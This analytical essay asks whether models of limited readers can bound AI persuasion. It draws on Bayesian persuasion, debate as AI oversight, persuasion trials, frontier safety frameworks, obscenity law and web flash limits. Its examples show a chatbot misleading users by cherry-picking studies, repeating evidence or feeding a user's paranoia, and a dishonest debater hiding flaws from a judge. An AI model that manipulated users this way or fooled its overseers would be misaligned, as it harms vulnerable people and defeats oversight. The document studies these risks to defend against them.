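*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) builds its theory on the condition that a Bayesian reader's possible beliefs after reading a text must average out to the belief they held before. If the patient expected the text to raise their belief on average, they would already have raised it. So a text that might make them more suspicious must also have some chance of reassuring them.

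Imagine 100 such patients. Their beliefs after reading must still average 1 per cent, so they add up to 100 percentage points. Each patient who stops the medication accounts for at least 50 of those points, so at most two can stop. For a reader who starts with belief *p* and acts at belief *t*:

P(reader acts) ≤ *p* / *t*

This assumes that the patient's estimate is accurate, so the medication really does harm one such patient in 100. A second bound doesn't need that assumption. The patient starts with odds of 1 to 99 and acts at even odds, so they must read something that the chatbot would write at least 99 times as often about a harmful drug as about a harmless one. Even if it always writes this about harmful drugs, it can write it about harmless ones at most once in 99 times. If the claim is false, then, the patient acts on it at most about 1 per cent of the time:

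P(reader acts | claim is false) ≤ *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)/*t*

Like an encryption proof, this guarantee covers every strategy, including those of an AI far cleverer than the patient. It also leaves the AI useful, because if the drug is harmful, the AI can still persuade every patient to stop taking it. A bound based on total variation distance restricts good advice as tightly as bad advice.

The bound protects people only from false beliefs. The warning about bleach and ammonia is true, so a poisoner who reasons perfectly will learn from it. The bound also weakens when the claim is plausible or the reader is cautious. A patient who would stop at a 2 per cent chance of harm could act on the false claim almost half the time.

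Kamenica and Gentzkow's main example shows how much a persuader can achieve within these limits. A judge knows that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, works out that an implicated defendant has a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, and convicts all 60, which is the maximum the first formula allows.

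### Knowing how the AI chose the text

The judge in this example sees how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the prosecutor must report its outcome honestly. A chatbot user usually sees only the reply.

Suppose the patient believes that the chatbot looked up one study and reported what it found. Studies of harmful drugs always detect the harm, and studies of harmless drugs wrongly report harm once in 100 times. A report of harm then raises the patient's belief that the drug is harmful from 1 per cent to just over 50, and they stop taking it. But suppose the chatbot searched through 100 independent studies for one that found harm. Even if the drug is harmless, it will find at least one 63 per cent of the time. The patient calculated correctly and the chatbot quoted a real study, yet the chatbot can mislead the patient about a harmless drug 63 times as often as the patient assumed.

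Readers don't need to know exactly what an AI has left out. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025), the sender gathers evidence privately and chooses what to disclose. The reader doesn't know how many experiments the sender could run. Under general conditions, the sender can still do as well as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor. The averaging condition still holds as long as the reader puts the right probabilities on what the sender might be hiding. It is hard to see where a chatbot's users would get those probabilities.

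### Readers who make mistakes

Psychologists have documented for decades that people also misapply Bayes' rule. Researchers who study protocols list the steps a customer might get wrong, while *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) describes errors in reasoning with a formula. For many common errors, the reader's belief is a fixed distortion of the correct one. The correct beliefs still average out to the starting belief, so one can calculate which correct belief would lead the reader to act and use it as the threshold.

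A reader might move only halfway from their old belief to the correct new one. The patient would then reach 50 per cent only when the correct belief was 99 per cent, so the first bound would fall from 2 per cent to about 1 per cent. If they moved only 40 per cent of the way, even conclusive proof would leave them at 40.6 per cent, and no single message could make them stop. But *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that a sender can often gain by persuading such readers in steps, which never helps against a true Bayesian. A second conclusive message would take this patient from 40.6 to 64.4 per cent.

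Other mistakes make people easier to persuade. In the most common model of such mistakes, two numbers describe the reader. The first, α, is the weight they give to their starting belief, and the second, β, is the weight they give to the evidence. If evidence is *L* times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, then:

reader's new odds = (old odds)^α × *L*^β

A Bayesian has α = β = 1. When α is below 1, the reader neglects how rare such things are, and when β is above 1, they read too much into the evidence. For a reader who acts at 50 per cent, the bound becomes:

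P(reader acts | claim is false) ≤ (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(α/β)

The table gives the result for the patient who starts at 1 per cent.

| Reader | α | β | Acts on the false claim at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives evidence half its proper weight | 1 | 0.5 | 0.01% |
| Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 1% |
| Gives the starting belief half its proper weight | 0.5 | 1 | 10% |
| Gives evidence twice its proper weight | 1 | 2 | 10% |
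| Makes both of the last two mistakes | 0.5 | 2 | 32% |
| Ignores the starting belief | 0 | 1 | 100% |

So a reader class could include imperfect reasoners if we could show that α/β never falls below some known value for anyone in it. But the Bayesian can't serve as the worst case for all readers, because de Clippel and Zhang prove that, among a broad family of updating rules, none makes readers easier to persuade than another in every situation.

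*Correlation neglect*, the mistake of treating repeated reports of the same evidence as independent, is especially damaging in a long conversation, where a chatbot could easily describe one study in ten different ways. For a reader who makes this mistake, hearing one fact *K* times has the same effect as setting β to *K*. After ten repetitions, the patient's bound rises from 1 per cent to 63 per cent, and the fact need be only 1.6 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

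Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that a sender with an unlimited number of messages can make a reader who neglects the correlation between them believe anything. A worst-case bound over such readers therefore rules nothing out, even though they are not malicious and make only one kind of error.

### Persuasion without new information

A chatbot can also change people's minds by reinterpreting what they already know. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies readers who don't invent their own explanations but compare the ones they have heard and adopt the one that makes the known facts most likely.

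In one of their examples, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor assumes that all five had the same chance of success, and puts the next company's chances at 57 per cent. The entrepreneur replies that things changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises the investor's estimate to 80 per cent. The probability of this exact record is 8.3 per cent under the new explanation and 1.7 per cent under the original, so the investor prefers the new one even if the original is true. If the investor would consider any explanation, the entrepreneur could raise the estimate to 99 per cent.

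There is still a limit, because an explanation can't both fit the facts well and move beliefs a long way. If somebody thinks a claim is improbable, an explanation that says the facts would occur only if the claim were true makes those facts improbable too. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that, whatever explanation the persuader offers:

new belief ≤ old belief / P(known facts | reader's own explanation)

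The man who talks to a chatbot every evening and comes to think that his family is plotting against him might start with a belief of 1 per cent. If recent events had a probability of 10 per cent by his own account, the chatbot can raise his belief to 10 per cent at most. But he might instead mention six small events, such as his sister not calling or his brother leaving early, each of which had an even chance of happening. By his own account, the probability of all six is 1 in 64, so the limit rises to 64 per cent. The chatbot can say that a plot would explain them all. With a seventh such event, the limit passes 100 per cent and so no longer rules anything out.

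Anyone's week contains more than seven such events, so the bound is useful only when the facts are few or people already have a good explanation for them. For example, it would be very hard to persuade drivers that red lights mean go. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that more facts make persuasion harder if they can be read only one way, and easier if they are open to interpretation. Checking the chatbot's facts wouldn't help the man, because everything it mentioned really happened.

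A second adviser might help, because when persuaders compete, the winning explanation tends to make the past look inevitable, which gives people little reason to change their minds. That would keep the man near his original 1 per cent, but it would also keep a patient near 1 per cent if the medication really were harmful.

### A judge who can only check

Computer scientists have also tried limiting the reader's computing power. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue about a question, and a human judge decides who won. In their theoretical analysis, they model the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time.

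Suppose the question is whether White can force a win from a certain chess position. The judge can't examine every possible game, but can let two AIs play one out and check that the moves are legal. If both play perfectly, the result gives the right answer. Irving and his colleagues proved that this method lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. With one AI, the judge could settle only questions whose answers have short proofs.

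Limited computing power reduces the damage an attacker can do in cryptography, but here it makes the judge easier to fool. The judge in the theorem is safe because the other AI exposes any lie and the judge never makes a mistake about the single step it has to check. The model does not include a judge who is tired, flattered or frightened.

The proof also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In 2020, after watching people debate, Beth Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which can arise without it. A dishonest debater could make a long argument in which every step looked plausible. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step.

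For example, someone might argue that a large number is prime because it has no factors in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and then divide each half again in the same way. An opponent who has run a quick test knows that the number isn't prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But they would have to find a factor to say which one, and that could take longer than the age of the universe. Here the opponent could show the judge the test, but most disputed questions have no such test.

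Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras have since repaired part of the theory. In 2023 they designed debates that an honest AI with limited computing power can win, even against a much more powerful liar, if people could in principle answer the question through a long but manageable series of judgements. In a 2025 version, one AI breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true, but doesn't have to find the flaw. This works if tiny changes in those estimates don't change the conclusion. An argument with a thousand essential steps doesn't meet that condition, because lowering the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 per cent lowers the probability of the whole argument to about 37 per cent.

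Debate has also worked fairly well with human judges. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who judged debates about a story they couldn't read gave the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. These judges were still wrong about one time in eight, and someone chatting with an ordinary assistant has no opposing AI to point out the assistant's mistakes.

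### How far AI moves people's opinions

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest trials of AI persuasion so far. The researchers asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talk to one of 19 language models, and rate the statement again. The models argued for assigned positions on 707 issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a group that had no persuasive conversation.

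The most persuasive model without special training was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which shifted opinions by nearly 12 points. The researchers estimated that a developer who combined the best model, instructions and training could shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

Some methods made much more difference than others:

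- Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different training differed by 3.5 points.
- Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.
- Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points.
- Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

Most of these methods put more factual claims into the conversation, and they often made those claims less reliable. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. But inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to persuade people, since telling another model to make up facts didn't make it significantly more persuasive.

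*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer set of trials comparing AI with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. The debaters reached 9.7 after they practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place. The AI averaged about 14 points, and none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did reliably better.

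The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write about 50 words at a time and wait a minute and a half before replying. Normally it wrote nearly 300 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under these limits.

People in these trials were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had made things up, and false claims were about as closely linked to persuasion as true ones. This is a problem for the Bayesian model, which assumes that readers know how reliable the text is. In the *Science* trials, though, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, and it is reasonable to give some weight to a source with that record.

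AI affects behaviour as well as opinions. In the 2026 trials, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had an unrelated conversation, while those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and Wagner's team point to earlier evidence that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. The Bayesian bound assumes that people act when their belief passes a threshold, but if the two effects are uncorrelated, a limit on how far a text moves beliefs may not limit what people do.

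### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

All these trials paid people to talk with an AI that was trying to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to everyday use. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to using it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

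Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers estimate that in a vote among participants on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21. The hidden campaign failed mostly because it had too few chances to persuade people. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40 per cent of the people with the biased version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

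Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. That seems right when a company is trying to shift an electorate, but it is less reassuring in the case of the man who worries about his family, because he raises the subject himself every evening.

### Is there a stable limit?

Persuasion trials don't support such a limit. They measure averages for particular models, topics and people, and those averages have already changed. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds, even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a new model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements,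 by amounts that varied from model to model.

Hackenburg and Tappin's team mention theories that propose hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. Such limits may well exist, but an experiment that keeps finding larger effects hasn't reached them. The effects do fade. When Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring about opinions, but the fading doesn't undo an action someone took the same evening.

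An average also doesn't show how the change is spread. A shift of 16 points could mean that everybody moved by 16, or that 16 people in 100 went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the rest didn't change. The evidence suggests the first is closer to the truth. Tailoring arguments to individuals would have helped much more if people differed greatly in what persuades them, and the AI's advantage over humans was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups that the 2026 trials examined. But these were broad groups of people who had signed up for online surveys, so the results can't rule out the one-in-a-million reader whom a worst-case claim might be about.

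Larger samples would help only slowly. Even if none of the 76,977 participants in the *Science* trials had come to serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 26,000. At that rate, if 100 million users each had one such conversation, nearly 3,900 of them would come to serious harm.

### The six tests

Limits on how readers reason do best on the tests where limits on answer length do worst. The Bayesian bound covers unforeseen strategies, allows a useful system, and doesn't weaken as AI becomes more capable. It also holds under repeated use, because the chance that a false claim *ever* raises the patient's belief in it to 50 per cent stays at about 1 per cent, even if the chatbot argues for years.

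The first difficulty is measurement. Economists can estimate α and β in a laboratory, but the bound also depends on each reader's starting belief and threshold for each claim. In *Bayesian persuasion*, which tries to apply the theory to persuasive AI, the economist Tadepalli expects that in most cases even defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible. The experimental averages are much easier to measure, but they cover only the strategies that somebody has tried.

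Failures are also hard to see. One patient stopping a harmless drug doesn't refute a bound of 1 per cent, because the bound allows for one such patient in 100. Researchers could refute it by measuring many people's starting beliefs and then showing them harmless false claims, but they couldn't ethically run the same test on the claims that matter most.

Manufacturers could fix a failed wireless protocol by changing its software, but nobody can fix base-rate neglect in readers that way, so any repair has to be made to the AI. A developer could slow the AI's replies, which reduced its average effect to that of a coached debater. The developer could also make the AI report every study it found instead of the one that suits its argument, which would make the patient's assumption about how it chose the evidence more accurate. Readers would still have to notice when ten paragraphs describe the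 same study.

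## Which limited readers do safety frameworks, law and product standards already use?

Security evaluators and AI companies classify people who might cause harm by their skill and resources. Courts once judged a book by its effect on the most susceptible reader, but they dropped that test because it limited adults to books suitable for children, and they now mostly consider an average person. Web designers follow a measured limit on flashing images. All these rules are workable as policy, but only the limit on flashing comes close to supporting a proof.

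### Scoring an attack

Almost any smart card or firewall will fail against somebody with enough time and money. The *Common Criteria*, an international standard for testing such products, therefore asks how much *attack potential* somebody would need to break one. Evaluators look for possible attacks and give each one points for five factors:

| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
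| Time | A day or less: 0 | More than six months: 19 |
| Expertise | Layman: 0 | Experts in several fields: 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Closely guarded: 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited: 0 | Difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Several custom-built tools: 9 |

Suppose the easiest attack takes one expert (6 points) up to a month (4), with specialised equipment (4), easy access (1) and public information (0), for a total of 15. Under the standard, a score of 14 to 19 is "moderate", so the product withstands attackers in the two lower classes but not moderate attackers. A product can pass the strictest test even if an attack on it exists, as long as the attack scores at least 25.

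This gives buyers an adversary class for products that nobody can prove secure, and lets them see which attackers it excludes. But evaluators can score only the attacks they think of, whereas a reduction also covers attacks they haven't thought of. The score also depends on the help available to an attacker. If an AI system enabled a layman (0 points) to carry out the same attack in a week (1 point), the score would fall from 15 to 6, in the lowest class, even though the product was the same.

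### Novices and experts

AI companies use similar classes to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has three tiers for chemical and biological risks. A model reaches the second tier if it gives novices, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", meaningful help that enables them to create known threats. It reaches the third tier if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can do all the laboratory work itself once connected to the equipment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its High and Critical thresholds in almost the same words.

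The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, also has two classes. The first is "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". The second is a "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. The concern is that such a team could use a model in place of a scientist it would otherwise have to recruit from perhaps a few hundred in the world.

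Neither company claims to have proved anything about these people. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, which is a relative standard with no numerical threshold. Anthropic expects to meet the standard but says it can't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use a baseline fixed in the past. OpenAI compares a novice who uses the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For well-resourced teams, Anthropic compares against a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed date keeps a series of small increases in risk from passing unnoticed. But experimenters can't send a control group back to 2021, so they usually give it today's internet instead.

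The classes keep changing. Anthropic (2026) records that it added a threshold for moderately resourced state programmes in March 2025 and, two months later, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards has to stop. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new weapons to better match the danger it had in mind. Cryptographers revise their key lengths because somebody has found a faster attack or built a faster computer, whereas Anthropic's revisions depend more on its own judgement about which people to worry about.

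### What novices did with AI

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. According to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), written by a researcher who worked on the trial that followed, nobody knew at the time whether a model with such scores would help a novice at a laboratory bench.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes a trial that ran from June to August 2025. The organisers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for the main stages of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

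*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2 per cent of the people with AI (four people) completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without (five people). With so few successes, the true effect of AI could plausibly be anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to nearly tripling it.

The trial's other results slightly favored the AI group. It did better in 16 of 17 parts of the work, though Active Site found that this trend was not statistically significant. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that people with AI needed less time and fewer attempts to grow cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show people how to handle equipment.

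AI helped much more when the work was on a computer. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices with AI did better than those without it, and on some tasks they did better than experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

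### Does a novice stay a novice?

Researchers can establish who counts as a novice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for its non-experts. Its recruiters invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. The recruiters checked each person's degree, courses and experience with language models by hand, and ended up with 527 usable red teams (testers who play the attacker) across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

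Someone with an undergraduate degree still has only that degree after using a chatbot, so the class stays the same under this definition. But a safety argument depends on what novices can do, and AI can change that without changing their qualifications.

Wrong advice from the AI was partly what held novices back in the laboratory trial. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined transcripts of the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models of mid-2025 frequently made mistakes. Developers are correcting these mistakes, and the models of 2026 are more accurate. A lack of *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by doing something and can't easily learn from text, would be a fairly stable limit, but it doesn't fully explain the trial's results.

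More skilled people in a class may gain more from AI than the least skilled. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* suggests that its results may differ from those of projects in which AI sped up trained researchers, because expertise affects how much help people get from AI. Someone near the top of the skill range the class allows might recognise a bad answer and ask again. A trial of complete beginners could therefore miss the members of the class who matter most.

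Some definitions already leave out the user's skill. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks includes a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal, so it matters little whether the user is a novice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported in August that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the Critical level.

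Limits on money, materials and equipment last longer. The trial's organisers gave participants a laboratory, but an attacker would have to obtain one and avoid attention. A chatbot can't supply a laboratory, and restricting access to specialised machines could enforce this limit.

Even so, the trial rules out the simplest worst-case claim, that novices can't do the work, because nine of them did, five without AI. The companies respond to this uncertainty with caution. In *ChatGPT agent*, its safety report for a product released in July 2025, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI can justify this precaution without being certain where the threshold lies, but a proof would require that certainty.

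### The most susceptible reader in court

OpenAI's framework covers people whom a text might harm directly in much less detail. OpenAI describes three tiers for each of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. Courts have been trying to define such readers for much longer, especially in cases about obscene books.

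In the 1860s Henry Scott, a metal broker in Wolverhampton, sold a pamphlet, *The Confessional Unmasked*, which reproduced sexually explicit passages from Catholic writings on confession. He sold it at cost because he wanted to discredit the Church. Magistrates ordered 252 copies destroyed, and in *Regina v. Hicklin* (1868) the Court of Queen's Bench upheld the order, ruling that Scott's motive was no defence. Chief Justice Cockburn's test was whether a text that might reach people "whose minds are open to such immoral influences" tended to "deprave and corrupt" them.

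American courts adopted this test and often applied it to isolated passages. It is close to a worst-case reader model, since a book that would not harm most readers was still obscene if it might corrupt a susceptible few. In 1913 Judge Learned Hand complained that the test would "reduce our treatment of sex to the standard of a child's library", but he felt bound by precedent and let the prosecution go ahead.

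Twenty years later Judge John Woolsey allowed James Joyce's *Ulysses* into the United States. He judged it by its effect on a person with average sexual instincts, whom he compared with the "reasonable man" in the law of negligence. To check whether his own reaction was unusual, he asked two friends separately, and both agreed with him. Two friends are a very small sample, but Cockburn hadn't consulted any readers.

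The Supreme Court rejected the older approach in 1957. A judge had fined Alfred Butler $100 for selling a novel to a police officer in Detroit, under a Michigan law against offering the public books that might corrupt young people. In *Butler v. Michigan*, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote for a unanimous court that the law would "reduce the adult population of Michigan to reading only what is fit for children". He compared this to burning down a house to roast a pig, and noted that Michigan already had a separate law to protect children.

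Four months later, *Roth v. United States* explicitly abandoned the *Hicklin* test. Courts now had to consider how the dominant theme of the whole work would affect "the average person, applying contemporary community standards". The Court still upheld the conviction of Samuel Roth, a publisher who had sent obscene material through the post.

England followed in 1959, when Parliament told courts to consider the effect of a work as a whole on the people likely to read it. The Court of Appeal later asked whether the work would corrupt a "significant proportion" of those readers. In a 1972 case about a shop whose customers were mostly middle-aged men, the House of Lords said that this proportion could be much less than half, as long as it wasn't negligible. It also held that the law protected people whom pornography had already corrupted, because they could be corrupted further.

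These judges changed the test because banning books to protect susceptible readers deprived everyone else of too much, as a filter that blocked every potentially harmful text would. They had not found that books were harmless to susceptible readers. Lawmakers could still protect children by controlling who bought a book. The Supreme Court allowed this in 1968, and in 2025 it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. Such checks are a form of verified access, and they work for children because a birth date is easy to verify, but no document shows whether an adult is easily led.

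### The average consumer

European consumer law also judges a statement by how an average person would understand it. In 1998 the EU's Court of Justice described this person as "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". In an earlier case about ice-cream bars labelled "+10%", the coloured strip advertising the extra ice cream covered more than a tenth of the wrapper. The Court thought reasonable shoppers would know that the strip's size need not match the amount of extra ice cream.

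German courts sometimes banned an advertisement if surveys showed that it misled 10 to 15 per cent of people. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices uses a different standard, the average consumer. It states that the test "is not a statistical test" and leaves national courts to judge how such a person would typically react. A company can't look up the weights that the average consumer gives to prior beliefs (α) and new evidence (β).

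The legal standard of the average consumer has recently become more realistic. In 2024 the Court of Justice considered an Italian lender that had offered customers loans and unrelated insurance at the same time. It ruled that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions, so courts needn't assume a perfectly rational reader. Courts must still decide case by case whether the way an offer is presented exploits such a bias.

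The directive has a separate rule for sales practices that are likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group whose members are especially vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. If the trader could have foreseen this, courts must judge the practice by its effect on the average member of that group. An advertisement for a miracle cure aimed at cancer patients would therefore face a stricter test than one for shampoo. But its effect on a single extremely credulous patient wouldn't decide the case, as the effect on one susceptible reader could under *Hicklin*.

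The EU's AI Act extends this kind of protection beyond sales. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers some ways a chatbot might manipulate a lonely pensioner, but somebody has to show that the chatbot exploited the pensioner's vulnerability. A chatbot that is agreeable to everyone may not have done so.

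### Three flashes a second

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the main international standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities, do not allow anything on a page to flash more than three times in any one second, unless the flashes are small or faint enough. The guidelines define a flash as a pair of opposite changes in brightness, and they specify how large the changes must be and how much of the visual field they must fill for the limit to apply.

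Flashing images can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy, roughly one person in 4,000. In December 1997 an episode of *Pokémon* showed red and blue frames alternating about 12 times a second, and ambulances took nearly 700 Japanese viewers, mostly children, to hospital. Doctors can study the condition by showing patients flashes at different rates and watching for abnormal brain waves, which often appear before a seizure begins. Most patients are sensitive to rates far above three a second, though a few react to slower flashes.

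Like *Hicklin*, this standard protects the most susceptible members of the audience, and does so almost completely. It restricts other adults very little, because very few pages need rapid flashing to be useful. So a rule for highly vulnerable readers can work if the harmful feature is easy to separate from what everyone else wants. In Frankfurter's Michigan case, the two were hard to separate because adults wanted to read the same passages that the state thought would corrupt children.

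The rule also works against deliberate attacks. In 2008, people tried to cause seizures by posting flashing animations on the forum of the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. Software that counts flashes can block such images regardless of who posted them or why.

### A small share of a very large number

Nobody has found an equivalent threshold for conversations with chatbots, but there are estimates of how many users may be especially vulnerable. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent seemed unusually emotionally attached to ChatGPT.

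ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change. The figures don't measure how many people ChatGPT made worse, because some might have been in the same state without it, and it may have helped others.

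These figures show how many people a reader class can leave out. A guarantee for 99.93 per cent of users could still omit everyone with signs of psychosis or mania, including a man who is increasingly certain that his family is plotting against him. There would be 560 disasters if ChatGPT's replies led just one in a thousand of those 560,000 people to do something terrible.

An English jury would probably regard 0.07 per cent of a book's readers as negligible. If the EU's rule for vulnerable groups applied to the conversation, it might protect them, because a company that publishes how many there are can hardly call them unforeseeable. The web guidelines protect an even smaller share, about 0.025 per cent of people, because doing so takes almost no effort.

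Another option would be to detect vulnerable users and treat them differently. Suppose a detector correctly classified 99 per cent of people in crisis and 99 per cent of everyone else. Among 800 million users, it would find about 554,000 of the 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and miss about 5,600. It would also wrongly flag about eight million others, or about 14 for every person it correctly identified. This might be acceptable if the detector only made ChatGPT's replies gentler. But if ChatGPT stopped talking to everyone the detector flagged, it would turn away millions of healthy people, as well as people in crisis who might have nobody else to talk to.

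It is also hard to say which replies are safe. OpenAI asked clinicians to judge its models' answers in difficult mental health conversations, and the clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. In an automated test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the company's updated model behaved as intended 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI had chosen difficult conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

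### Good enough for policy, or for a proof?

The six tests separate the flash limit from the classes based on people:

| Test | Novices and experts | Average and vulnerable consumers | Three flashes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can somebody measure it? | Background yes, ability only in trials | Roughly, through surveys and judgement | Yes, with software |
| Does failure show publicly? | After an attack, perhaps | Sometimes, through complaints | Usually, as seizures |
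| Does it cover unforeseen strategies? | No | Only once a court considers them | Yes, for flashing |
| Does it survive repeated use and progress? | Poorly, as AI supplies more skill | Partly, as courts can update it | Mostly, though screens change |
| Is the system still useful? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can people repair it? | Companies can revise thresholds | Slowly, through courts and laws | Yes, by changing the limit |

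A class can be good policy even when everybody knows it leaves some people out. Policymakers have to decide whom a company should plan for, how much inconvenience others should accept, and who pays when somebody gets hurt. The average consumer is a sensible standard for most advertisements, and the vulnerable-group rule covers some of the cases it handles badly. The novice class gives AI companies a reason to add safeguards before anyone has carried out an attack. Both classes are defensible if whoever uses them says who is left out and has another plan for those people.

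A proof needs a class whose definition implies something about what its members will do. The novices who completed the laboratory tasks showed that having only a basic technical background doesn't imply failure. The average consumer is a legal fiction, so calculating that this imaginary person would not be misled implies nothing about whether an actual user of the app would be.

The flash limit works differently because it restricts the page, not the reader. A program can prove that a video never flashes more than three times a second. Doctors provide the evidence that such videos rarely cause seizures, and if they are wrong, the standards body can lower the limit. Engineers and biologists divide the work in a similar way at a gated DNA machine.

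The closest rule for words may be the EU consumer directive's ban on false claims that a product can cure an illness. The ban applies whoever reads the claim, so it doesn't require a model of the customer. But somebody has to establish that the claim is false, which is much harder to automate than counting flashes. The ban also doesn't cover true statements, such as a chatbot agreeing that the man's sister hasn't called all week.
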